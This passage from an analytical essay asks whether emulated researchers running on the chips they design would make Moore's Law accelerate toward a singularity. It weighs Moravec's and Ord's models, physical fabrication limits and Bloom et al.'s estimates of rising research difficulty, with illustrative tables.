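| V = W | 18, 36, 72, 144 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | never |

Each upgrade doubles the researchers' speed, so a doubling takes less calendar time than the one before as long as it needs less than twice as much thinking. When V = W, every doubling needs exactly twice as much thinking as the last, so each takes the same calendar time. Under human engineers, chips would then have improved by the same amount every year, which is far slower than anything in the history of Moore's Law. So runaway growth doesn't depend on Moore's Law having been perfectly exponential, although it does depend on the other assumptions.

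A singularity can still be a long way off. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) assumed that speed grows at a rate equal to the speed raised to some power. Any power above 1 produces a singularity, but it arrives later as the power gets closer to 1. If growth starts at the pace of an 18-month doubling, the singularity arrives after 26 months with a power of 2, as in the original argument, after about 22 years with a power of 1.1, and after more than two centuries with a power of 1.01.

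Moravec also found growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. If speed x grows at a rate of x(1 + log x), the result is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithm restores the singularity. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a formula like the first because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Measurements of past progress could not distinguish such similar formulas, so it is more useful to argue about how long the first several doublings would take than about whether the curve has a singularity.

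### Why the parity date matters

None of these writers estimated what would have happened if the researchers had run on each year's chips throughout the history of Moore's Law. A rough calculation needs only a starting speed and a doubling time, which is two years here.

Starting at the parity date, emulated researchers would complete ten doublings in 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … years, or about 4 years, where human engineers would need 20. If they started before the parity date, at 1/1024 of human speed, the first doubling would take 2,048 years, the second 1,024, and all ten about 4,100. Emulated researchers who started in 1965 would therefore have had the chips of 1985 ready by 1969 if the parity date were 1965, but not until around the year 6057 if it were 1985.

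The table shows how long emulated researchers would need for one doubling if they ran on the hardware that human engineers would have produced by each year. It assumes a parity date of 2025.

| Hardware from | Researcher's speed (human = 1) | Calendar time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | about a billionth | about 2 billion years |
| 1985 | about a millionth | about 2 million years |
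| 2005 | 1/1024 | about 2,000 years |
| 2015 | 1/32 | 64 years |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 years |
| 2035 | 32 | 23 days |
| 2045 | 1,024 | 17 hours |

Moving the parity date back by ten years multiplies every time in the last column by 32, so the answer depends heavily on a date that nobody knows well, and also on what counts as affordable. The programmer Hal Finney, in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), quoted Moravec's 1988 forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Solomonoff thought $10 million was already enough in 1985. But if prices fell steadily between Moravec's two dates, a $10,000 machine would be powerful enough in about 2025, the same year as in Solomonoff's forecast. Both men were guessing at the computing power of the brain, so the agreement may be luck. In an essay quoted in Hanson's *Singularity*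 (1998), Yudkowsky predicted that computers would reach human equivalence around 2035.

In practice, nobody would replace human engineers with researchers who think a thousand times more slowly. Moravec's most realistic equation keeps the people at work and adds the computers' contribution to theirs:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 is the steady human contribution, and parity comes when the computers contribute as much as the people. With a two-year doubling time, the ten doublings before parity take 18 years instead of 20. Ten years before parity, the computers speed up research by only about 1.6%. The singularity comes two years after parity, compared with 2.9 years when the computers work alone. In this version, most of the recorded history of Moore's Law would have looked almost the same, because the computers would have been too slow to matter until shortly before parity.

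Emulated researchers also need software, which Chalmers thinks is a bigger obstacle to human-level AI than hardware. If the software arrived ten years after the hardware could run it at human speed, the first emulated researchers would start at 32 times human speed. By the stepwise sum, their speed would then reach infinity in about 46 days. In theory, a late start therefore makes the growth much more abrupt.

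### Many slow copies

A company could try to compensate for slow hardware by running more researchers. At 1/1024 of human speed, 1,024 copies produce one researcher-year of work per calendar year, and about ten million copies produce as much as 10,000 human engineers. If more copies fully made up for lower speed, the first doubling would take two years instead of 2,048, and the only obstacle would be the cost of the computers.

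But copies cannot divide up work in which each step depends on the last. A problem that takes a human engineer a week of connected thought would take a slow copy almost 20 years, no matter how many other copies were running.

Even when the work can be shared, researchers duplicate one another's efforts and spend time coordinating. Finney expected "friction" of this kind in Moravec's equations as the number of computers grew. Growth economists, whose notation Ord uses, represent it by raising research labour to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1. Suppose for illustration that λ is 1/2 for the number of researchers, while output rises in proportion to their speed. Then 1,024 copies get only 32 times as much done as one, and it takes about a million copies at 1/1024 of human speed to match a single person.

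The same loss applies after the parity date if better chips are used to run more researchers rather than faster ones. Suppose the machines start with as much research capacity as the human engineers had, and each doubling of hardware doubles their number. With λ at 1/2, their output rises by only 41% each time, and ten doublings take about 6.6 years instead of the 4 they would take with faster researchers. That is still much faster than the 20 years human engineers would need, provided the work can still be divided among more researchers.

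## The case that hardware would keep close to its old schedule

In the runaway calculation, emulated researchers finish in four years the ten doublings that would take human engineers 20 years. Two unrelated arguments put the answer closer to 20. The first is that Moore's Law has been regular for so long that we should trust the curve more than any theory of what drives it. The second is that wafers, machines and factories take time to make, however fast researchers think. The second argument is much stronger, though it doesn't support a figure as high as 20 years.

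### Trusting the curve

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky recalled asking Kurzweil about a chart of the computing power that $1,000 would buy. The line passed the power of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked whether a trend that human engineers had produced could continue unchanged once minds with a billion times as much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep the trend going.

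Yudkowsky took Kurzweil's answer to mean that the Moore's Law curve is fixed and machine intelligence provides whatever is needed to keep progress on it. That works only if chips become harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers become more capable, which is much the same coincidence that Yudkowsky found implausible. He added that Kurzweil had answered on the spot and might have changed his mind since.

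Kurzweil (2001), by contrast, found in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the growth rate of computing speed per dollar was itself growing. Across 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, the doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. He explained this with two feedback loops. People use each generation of methods to create the next, and they put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

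He also expected thinking speed to matter a lot. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium and who would use the time to make themselves faster still. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity is Near*, he wrote that growth rates would stay finite but become so extreme that they would appear to rupture human history. So he didn't expect hardware to keep a fixed schedule. One part of his impromptu reply still holds: progress speeds up smoothly, with no break at the parity date, because machines have been helping their designers all along.

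This version has not held up well since 2001. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, it would now be well under a year, but Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is about 1.7 years. The two measures differ somewhat, though probably not by enough to hide a continued acceleration. Kurzweil also wrote, in an essay on the website Edge, that designing a computer had become much quicker, but Intel used the extra computing power to keep its design cycle at about its old length. He expected transistor features to be only a few atoms wide by 2019, when a new technology would replace photolithography. Factories still print with light, and the smallest features they print are still dozens of atoms across.

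### Whether a pattern outlives its causes

A more careful defence of the curve relies on what psychologists call the outside view. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to picture the details and name a date that is too early. They do better if they recall when they finished last year. On this view, the best way to forecast progress in chips is to extend the past trend, and a detailed story about emulated researchers is the kind of reasoning that usually misleads people.

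Hanson is the best-known defender of the outside view, or forecasting from similar past cases, in this debate, but his use of it doesn't support the old schedule. He compared the arrival of machine intelligence with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which was followed by much faster growth. From those cases he forecast a new economy that would double every week to month. Kurzweil started from the history of computing and got a different answer. Yudkowsky mentions someone who used past beliefs in a coming new world as the comparison, none of which came true. The outside view works well when everyone agrees on which past cases are similar, but people disagree about that here.

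The main argument against trusting the curve comes from the economist Robert Lucas. In the decades before 1976, economists observed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, but they observed this while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that a pattern can break when someone changes the conditions that produced it. Researchers who thought at human speed produced the curve of Moore's Law, so it might not hold in the thought experiment, where researchers think faster.

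Yudkowsky pointed out that minds running a million times faster than ours would experience 18 months as one and a half million years. He asked whether anyone would still predict that they'd need 18 calendar months to produce their next generation of computers. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly argues that nobody would extend a trend to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could wipe out humanity; they would work out the bomb's effects.

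I find this convincing as an argument against simply extrapolating the trend, but it doesn't establish how much minds running a million times faster would speed up hardware progress. Someone who thinks the time needed to make wafers limits progress can reply that the next generation would take six months instead of 18, with nearly all of that spent waiting. Yudkowsky also conceded that "difficulty" and "knowledge" are hard to measure, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can go wrong in many ways.

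### What standard growth models would add

Hanson separately objected that Yudkowsky's model is too stark. Standard growth models normally include capital (here laboratories, machines and factories) and investment as well as labour and technology. In the same comments, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he said that improvements can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Elsewhere in the debate he argued that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

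Yudkowsky agreed that running researchers on the hardware they develop does not guarantee faster progress. If the returns to research are low enough, these researchers progress more slowly than researchers who work at a constant speed.

Putting capital back into the model slows the predicted progress. Suppose, for illustration, that research output depends on thought raised to the power 2/3 and equipment raised to the power 1/3. A thousandfold increase in thought with the same equipment then raises output only a hundredfold, but that would still make progress much faster than the old schedule. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds that standard growth models predict explosive growth if AI can substitute for human labour and people can keep adding more of it. So although Hanson's objection is a good reason to distrust the 36-month figure,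 it does little to show that the pace would stay the same.

### If the industry set its own pace

Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who described Moore's Law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Yudkowsky similarly allowed in a footnote that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to match the pace everyone expected, while the underlying difficulty rose and fell much less regularly. He saw no easy way to check this.

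From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of what each generation of chips would need and when. They coordinated because a new process requires machines, chemicals and design software from many companies at once, and a company that is ready two years early may have to wait for the others. If the roadmaps set the pace, faster researchers might at first have made research cheaper without making chips arrive sooner.

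However, a plan can slow progress more easily than it can speed it up. Intel intended to introduce its 10-nanometre process in about 2016 but did not use it for volume production until 2019, so by then the difficulty of the work, rather than the plan, was determining the pace. Lucas's warning also applies to plans, because people revise them when conditions change. A company whose researchers could deliver in six months what its rivals had scheduled for two years would have strong reason to sell it early.

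### Why a minimum duration rules out infinity

The argument from physical time doesn't depend on trusting any trend. Ord builds it on what he calls the generation time, which is how long one full turn of a feedback loop takes. If the nth turn ends at time tₙ, its generation time is

Tₙ = tₙ − tₙ₋₁

His example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps that each last that long. For chips, one turn of the feedback loop lasts from when researchers start work on a new generation until automated researchers are running on it.

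Suppose no turn can take less than six months. The researchers can then complete at most 20 turns in ten years. Each turn improves the chips by a finite amount, so the total improvement is also finite. The same reasoning applies to any other period, so the chips never become infinitely fast. The 36-month sum and the hyperbola from Moravec's equations reach infinite speed in a finite time only because they let the time per doubling shrink towards zero.

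Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let A be the capability of the system and ΔAₙ the amount that the nth turn adds to it. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

Σ Tₙ converges, and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞

A singularity requires that the durations of infinitely many turns add up to a finite time and that the improvements add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. Exceeding one by a huge margin does not make up for missing the other. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each turn multiplies A by 2^A, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to A.

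Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. A generation that takes one year and doubles chip speed has the same doubling time as one that takes two years and quadruples it. The doubling time can therefore shrink towards zero even if every generation takes as long as before, provided each brings a bigger improvement than the last.

If each turn takes some minimum time, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, but it can still outpace every exponential. For example, if each turn adds A² to A, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806. An exponential multiplies by the same number every turn, but here the multipliers are 3, 7 and 43, and they keep rising.

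### How long the steps take

Ord thinks designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. The other durations below are rough industry norms that vary a good deal between companies.

| Work | Typical duration | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a leading processor | 2 to 4 years | thinking and computation |
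| Producing the first samples of a finished design | 4 to 6 months | fabrication and testing |
| Moving a wafer through a leading-edge factory | 3 to 5 months | processing and queueing |
| Developing a manufacturing process | 5 years or more | thinking and experiments |
| Building and equipping a factory | 2.5 to 4 years | construction |
| Building one EUV machine | a year or more | construction |
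| Developing a new kind of lithography | decades | thinking, experiments and construction |

A company can design a chip faster if it keeps the chip simple and uses an established manufacturing process. Google took about 15 months to design its first AI chip, have it made and deploy it in its data centres. New kinds of transistor take much longer. Researchers at Berkeley demonstrated the fin-shaped transistor in the late 1990s, and Intel began selling chips that used it in 2012. EUV lithography took more than 30 years to get from the first laboratory images in the 1980s to chips on sale.

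Manufacturers partly offset these delays by working on several generations at once, which gives customers new chips more often. TSMC started volume production of new processes in 2020, 2022 and 2025, although each took longer to develop than the time between launches. This overlap doesn't help emulated researchers in the same way, because an idea makes them faster only after it has been developed and built into a finished chip.

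### A doubling with a physical part

None of the writers above gives the following example, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a 24-month doubling consists of 18 months of thinking and then 6 months of fabrication. Emulated researchers start at human speed and move onto each new generation of chips as it arrives. The thinking takes half as long each time, and the fabrication always takes 6 months. Successive doublings take

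24, 15, 10.5, 8.25, …

months, and approach 6. Ten of them take 8 years. With no physical part they would take 4, and human engineers would need 20.

The result depends heavily on how the 24 months are split between thinking and physical work. Over ten doublings, the thinking takes about twice its original length in total, while the physical work takes ten times its original length. Counting one more of the 24 months as physical work instead of thinking therefore adds about eight months to the total.

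| Physical part of the first 24 months | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time approached |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 years | zero |
| 6 months | 8 years | 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 years | 12 months |
| 18 months | 16 years | 18 months |
| all 24 months | 20 years | 24 months |

A new design on an existing process is probably close to the 6-month row, since fabrication takes about that long. A new process belongs in a lower row, because experiments and factory construction take up much more of the time. Moore credited most of the early progress to manufacturing, so the lower rows matter a great deal for transistor counts. But only the last row keeps the old schedule, and it requires that thinking take no time today, which is unlikely given how many engineers chip companies employ.

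These schedules follow the pattern Ord expects from a feedback loop with a minimum duration. Growth starts at the human pace, speeds up as thinking time shrinks, and then settles into a faster exponential. In the 6-month case, hardware ends up improving four times as fast as before, so a decade of progress takes two and a half years. Ord makes the same point about AI research, where a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even without a singularity.

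### Whether faster researchers would shorten the physical work

The obvious reply is that fast researchers would not just wait for slow equipment. Yudkowsky argues that nobody has had much reason to build very fast laboratory equipment, because slow human brains would still have limited the pace of research. Once equipment became the limit, people would spend more money on improving it. He suggests checking whether a field's equipment sits idle to tell what limits the field today. If a laboratory closes at night, its researchers are the limit. Particle accelerators and large telescopes are scheduled to the minute, which suggests that the equipment is the limit in those fields.

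By that test, chip manufacturing looks like particle physics. Leading factories run around the clock, all year, because their machines cost too much to leave idle. Yudkowsky accepts that better equipment takes time to build, and that this might hold back even very fast thinkers. He compares them to a civilization locked in a box with slow internet access, which would learn all it could from each observation while it looked for faster ways to act.

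Some of the physical time could be cut. A wafer commonly spends at least as long waiting for machines as being processed, and factories already let urgent wafers jump the queue. Eliminating the wait for every wafer would require many more machines, but it might halve the time wafers spend in the factory. Better-chosen experiments would also help. If a full test run takes three months and each run depends on the last, engineers can complete only four a year, so avoiding one bad run saves three months.

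Construction times vary too. TSMC began building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months, although it makes older kinds of chips. Better planning might explain part of the gap, and robots might eventually build factories faster than people do. Still, these examples suggest that the time could be cut by perhaps half, and physical work would have to take 99.9% less time to keep up with researchers who think a thousand times faster.

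In the 6-month example, halving fabrication time from the start cuts the time for ten doublings from 8 years to 5.5. If the physical part is 18 months, halving it cuts the total from 16 years to 8.5. These savings are large, but the doubling time still settles at 3 months in the first case and 9 months in the second.

Fabrication time might instead shrink with each generation. If it starts at 6 months and falls by 10% each time, ten doublings take about 6.3 years, and the equations reach infinity after 8 years. If fabrication in the nth generation takes 6/n months, ten doublings take about 4.5 years, but the equations never reach infinity.

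Yudkowsky himself doubts that a rapidly improving AI would wait for chip factories. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour, which compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year. He therefore expects such an AI to improve its software first and turn to new factories only after running out of faster options, which amounts to agreeing that the hardware loop is slow.

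### Bigger steps between tests

Researchers who can't shorten the physical work could try to get more out of each round of it. In the examples so far, every round doubles the speed of chips, however much thinking came before it. Suppose instead that each round lasts 6 months, that the researchers keep thinking while they wait, and that every 18 subjective months of thought doubles chip speed again. The first round makes chips only 26% faster. After six rounds, or three years, they are about 210 times as fast. In the seventh, the researchers do 105 subjective years of thinking, which at the same rate is worth 70 doublings.

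Nobody could design a chip 70 doublings ahead without building the generations in between. But the calculation shows that slow fabrication keeps hardware near a steady pace only if researchers must also take small steps, testing each one before attempting the next.

The industry's experience suggests that faster researchers would still have to improve chips in modest steps. With its delayed 10-nanometre process, Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single step, and its chief executive later said that the target had been too aggressive. Intel's engineers had only a few years to think about that step, and automated researchers with a century's worth of thinking time might manage a larger one. But some of the problems in such cases came from how materials behaved in the factory, and more thinking helps with those only if someone has already made the relevant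 measurements.

### Limits of the present technology

Faster researchers would also reach the limits of silicon chips sooner. One limit comes from heat. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts on its gate to change the current tenfold, so cutting the current by a factor of 100,000 to switch it off takes at least 0.3 volts. This is a large part of why engineers couldn't keep lowering the supply voltage in the 2000s, and more research can't remove this limit from a transistor that works in the usual way.

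Size sets another limit. Silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart, and when a transistor's gate is only a few nanometres long, electrons leak through by quantum tunnelling even when the transistor is off. Names such as "3-nanometre" now label generations of technology, and most features on those chips are considerably larger. Some parts have almost stopped shrinking. The basic memory cell in the most widely used version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process is the same size as in the 5-nanometre process before it.

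Physics allows far more computing than silicon chips deliver. Yudkowsky calculates that the 20 watts a human brain uses could power about 7 × 10²¹ one-bit operations a second at room temperature, if each used the minimum energy for an irreversible operation. He estimates that the brain's connections carry about 10¹⁴ signals a second, so even at a million times human speed, there would be enough energy for about 70 operations per signal. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics permits. However, *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* describes the ultimate limits of computation as not that far off, and a replacement for silicon as possible but far from guaranteed.

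Reaching that extra room would mean developing a new technology, which has been the slowest kind of loop. Suppose silicon has seven doublings left and its replacement would take human engineers 20 years, including five years of physical work. In the 6-month example, emulated researchers use up the seven doublings in about 6.5 years, by which time they think 128 times as fast as people. The replacement's 15 years of thinking then take them about six weeks, but the physical work still takes five years. They would have the new technology after about 11.6 years, compared with 34 for human engineers.

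## How far the rising difficulty of chip research cancels the speed-up

The runaway calculation assumes that every doubling of chip speed takes the same amount of research, but growth still accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much as the last. Economists' estimates of how quickly chip research has become harder imply that each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. That increase was a heavy burden for human engineers, but it would barely slow researchers whose own speed doubled each time.

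### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping Moore's Law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers from spending, using a method set out in an earlier version of the paper (2017). They added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, using patents to estimate how much of the budget went to semiconductors at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This number includes spending on test wafers and computers, and it gives less weight to weaker researchers as long as they earn less.

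By this measure, research effort grew by about 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, an 18-fold increase. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Since 18 times the effort produced the same growth rate, each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to it. Bloom and colleagues assumed steady growth rather than measuring it each year, but any slowdown in Moore's Law would make the fall in productivity larger.

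The 18-fold figure also depends on which research counts. When the economists scaled every company's budget by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose only 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel and its rival AMD alone gave a 352-fold rise, but in 1971 Intel was a new company that did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

### The research equation

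Growth economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones, one of the study's authors, introduced in 1995:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip, and Ȧ is how much it rises per year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and a value of 1 means there is no duplication. The exponent β measures diminishing returns, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect" because people find the easy ideas first.

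Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0, a constant staff keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. If β is above 0, the same staff produce slower and slower growth, so a company that wants to keep up the pace must keep hiring. Growth stays steady only when L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

β = λ × (growth rate of L) / (growth rate of A)

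With λ at 1, the figures for chips give β = 7/35 = 0.2. Each doubling then takes about 1.15 times (2^0.2) as much research as the last. The returns to research, r, are 1/β = 5, so doubling all the research ever done on chips would bring five more doublings, or a 32-fold improvement.

β is only 0.2 for chips because, although the field needed 18 times as much research effort to maintain its pace, chips improved about three-million-fold over the same period. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5% a year, a little more slowly than in chips, but the economy's productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year, so β comes out above 3. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so fast that companies were willing to pay for ever more research. Chip research used up ideas quickly because so many researchers were working on it, but each idea used up added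 relatively little difficulty.

In the published version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. At 3.1, each doubling takes between eight and nine times as much research as the last. β looks higher still for crops, with estimates for corn between 4.5 and 7.2. Evidence that ideas in general are getting harder to find is therefore a poor guide to how an automated chip industry would behave.

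### Human engineers with permanently faster computers

Yudkowsky asked about engineers who had computers from ten years in the future. The research equation can extend his question to later generations of chips. None of the economists cited here worked out the following model, and its results are only as reliable as its assumptions.

Let S be the number of engineers and C the computing power of their tools, with λ at 1. If computers have an elasticity of ε, then

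Ȧ/A = δ S^(1−ε) C^ε A^(−β)

Historically, the engineers' computers improved along with the chips, so C grew as fast as A, while staff grew about 0.2 times as fast. For growth to stay steady, the gains from staff and computers must exactly cancel the rising difficulty:

β = 0.2(1−ε) + ε

If ε is 0.1, β is 0.28. This value is higher than 0.2 because better computers hid part of the rise in difficulty. The measure of research effort includes what companies spent on computers, but not the increase in how much computing each dollar bought over time.

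Now suppose the engineers always have computers 100 times as fast as their own chips would have given them. The growth equation becomes

Ȧ/A = δ × 100^ε × S^(1−ε) × A^(−0.2(1−ε))

With ε at 0.1, progress at first becomes 100^0.1, or 1.58, times as fast, and the doubling time falls from 18 months to about 11. But the engineers also reach the harder problems sooner, and the number of engineers still grows on its old schedule. Progress slows again until the extra difficulty cancels the whole benefit of the computers. By then, the natural logarithm of A is above its old path by

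ε ln(100) / (0.2(1−ε))

For an ε of 0.1, that is 0.46/0.18, or about 2.56. Dividing by ln 2 gives 3.7 doublings, or about five and a half years of progress at 18 months per doubling. The growth rate eventually returns to its original level, but chips stay permanently about five and a half years ahead of the original trend.

| ε | Doubling time at first | Lead after ten years | Lead in the long run |
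|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 17 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 0.05 | 14 months | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.1 | 11 months | 3.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.15 | 9 months | 5.5 years | 8.8 years |

The first row uses the value implied by Yudkowsky's guess of 17 months, and the other three cover the range that Intel's records suggest. The result is very sensitive to ε, partly because β is so low. When difficulty rises slowly, a small push lets engineers make a lot of progress before harder problems stop them. They also take a long time to reach that point. With ε at 0.1, the doubling time is still only 15 months after ten years and a little under 17 after twenty.

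The model leaves out any effect of better chips on hiring. If faster progress brought in more customers, and companies hired more engineers as a result, the lead would keep growing for longer. But ε probably falls as computers get very fast and the engineers' own thinking becomes the limit.

### When the researchers speed up too

In that model, better chips improve the tools but don't affect the number of engineers or how fast the engineers think. The exponent on A is −0.2(1−ε), which is negative for any ε below 1. Therefore, however useful the faster tools are, they give a head start that stops growing.

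If software replaces the engineers and a fixed number of copies run on the latest chips, S rises in proportion to A as well. Everything on the input side now grows with the output:

Ȧ/A = δ A^(1−β)

Growth accelerates if β is below 1. With the value of β from the model above, the exponent is 0.8(1−ε), which is positive. Once the engineers are replaced, better chips therefore speed up further growth instead of slowing it, even though chip research is exactly as difficult as before. Ord makes the same substitution for AI software, where the exponent on A in the equation for Ȧ becomes 1 + λ − β. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to several sectors that improve one another.

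Moravec's case V = W² corresponds to a β of 1/2, and his case V = W to a β of 1. The table below repeats the stepwise sum for the economists' estimates, assuming that the first doubling takes 18 months and that researchers upgrade after each doubling.

| Basis for β | β | Research per doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest count of chip research | 0.14 | 1.10 | 18, 9.9, 5.5, 3.0 months | 3.3 years |
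| Main estimate for chips | 0.2 | 1.15 | 18, 10.3, 5.9, 3.4 months | 3.5 years |
| Intel and AMD only | 0.39 | 1.31 | 18, 11.8, 7.7, 5.1 months | 4.3 years |
| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18 months | never |
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 8.6 | 18 months, then 6, 28 and 118 years | never |

Without any rise in difficulty, the time to infinity is 3 years, so the measured rise adds only about six months. Including the part of the rise that was hidden by better computers, with ε at 0.1, brings the total to 3.8 years.

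Yudkowsky argued that the difficulty of chip research can't have been rising steeply, but his argument left open whether a growing workforce had hidden the rise. The workforce did hide some of it, but far too little to slow emulated researchers to the industry's historical pace. If the first doubling took two years, a fixed number of emulated researchers would complete ten doublings in 4.7 years, compared with 4 if the difficulty stayed constant. A fixed number of human engineers would need about 40 years. The industry took 20 years for ten doublings, a pace that depended on constant hiring.

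A modest β is a much bigger obstacle if it comes from experiments than if it comes from thinking. In the earlier example, where the first doubling took 24 months, including 6 months of fabrication, ten doublings took 8 years. If each doubling takes 15% more thinking than the last but the same 6 months of fabrication, the total is 8.5 years. But the extra difficulty may also include more test wafers and longer experiments. If the physical work also grows by 15% each time, ten doublings take 13.6 years. The doublings get shorter until the fifth, which takes about a year, and then they lengthen again.

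Bloom and colleagues' spending figures don't separate the two. The history of chip factories suggests both have grown, since modern processes need many more steps than those of the 1970s. Companies might respond by running more experiments at once, as they have in the past, but that costs money and doesn't speed up experiments that have to wait for earlier results.

### Doubts about the inputs

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argued that four plausible assumptions could erase the 18-fold rise. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the figure to 8, as the economists' own narrow count had shown. Assuming that half of the remaining work concerned things like solar cells and sensors reduces it to 4. If the best people had also moved to software and the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many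 ideas, the rise disappears. If older and more bureaucratic companies also made research twice as hard to carry out, chip ideas had become twice as easy to find.

They called this a hypothetical exercise and said it was implausible that the number of researchers needed had stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors replied by asking whether anyone believed that the worldwide effort behind Moore's Law, adjusted for the quality of researchers, was the same in 1975 as in 2005. They had also tried to adjust for talent with wages. Guzey and colleagues think wages are a poor guide to talent, noting that Steve Wozniak, later a founder of Apple, earned only about 1.2 times the average graduate's income as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976.

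The outcome of this argument hardly matters for the question about emulated researchers. All four adjustments lower β and make runaway growth easier. Counting some omitted inputs would raise β. Chipmakers also benefited from advances in materials science and other fields, and Bloom and colleagues note that such help would make chip research look more productive than it was. But for β to reach 1, the true research input would have had to grow as fast as chips improved, about three-million-fold in 43 years, and no plausible correction to an 18-fold or even a 352-fold rise comes close to that.

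### Doubts about the output

The other main objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* concerns what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant growth rate. Guzey and colleagues consider a definition in which each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, while research effort had grown 18-fold, so by this definition each researcher had become about 64,000 times more productive. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they study exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards.

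This is a fair complaint about the paper's title, but it doesn't change the forecast. With a β of 0.2, research gets slightly harder per doubling and far easier per transistor. Both statements describe the same chips and researchers, so the time until the next doubling is the same in either unit.

Which property of a chip A stands for matters more. An emulated researcher needs speed, or more operations for the same money, and does not benefit from transistors as such. Clock rates have grown by only about a factor of 2 per decade since 2004, or 7% a year. If research effort kept growing at its average rate of 6.8% a year, β for clock speed has been about 1, which is the threshold. Engineers mostly worked on other improvements in those years, so this is not a fair test of what they could do, but it fits the limit that heat imposes. Operations per dollar have recently doubled every 1.7 years,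 and the same calculation gives them a β of about 0.17. The low β therefore supports an explosion in the amount of thinking that a given budget buys, though not necessarily in how fast each researcher thinks.

### Duplication among copies

If better chips mainly bring more researchers, duplicated work matters. Bloom and colleagues used a λ of 1, which assumes no duplication, for their main results. They also tried 3/4, which reduced the estimated yearly fall in chip research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. They said that economists had not agreed on a value.

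With a lower λ, adding copies helps less, but part of the historical rise in staff must also have gone into duplicated work, so the problems got harder more slowly than it seemed. If λ is 1/2, β falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the growth rate rises with A^(λ−β), or A^0.4, so progress still accelerates. The value of λ doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, because β is below λ whenever staff grew more slowly than chips improved.

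But duplication does slow the acceleration. With λ at 1/2, ten doublings take 7.7 years if the chips are used only to run more copies, compared with 6.6 years in the earlier calculation, which had no rise in difficulty. Chip companies also hired gradually, and Bloom and colleagues suspect that duplication is worse when research expands suddenly. Automated researchers whose numbers doubled every few months might therefore duplicate one another's work more than the historical record suggests.

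### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

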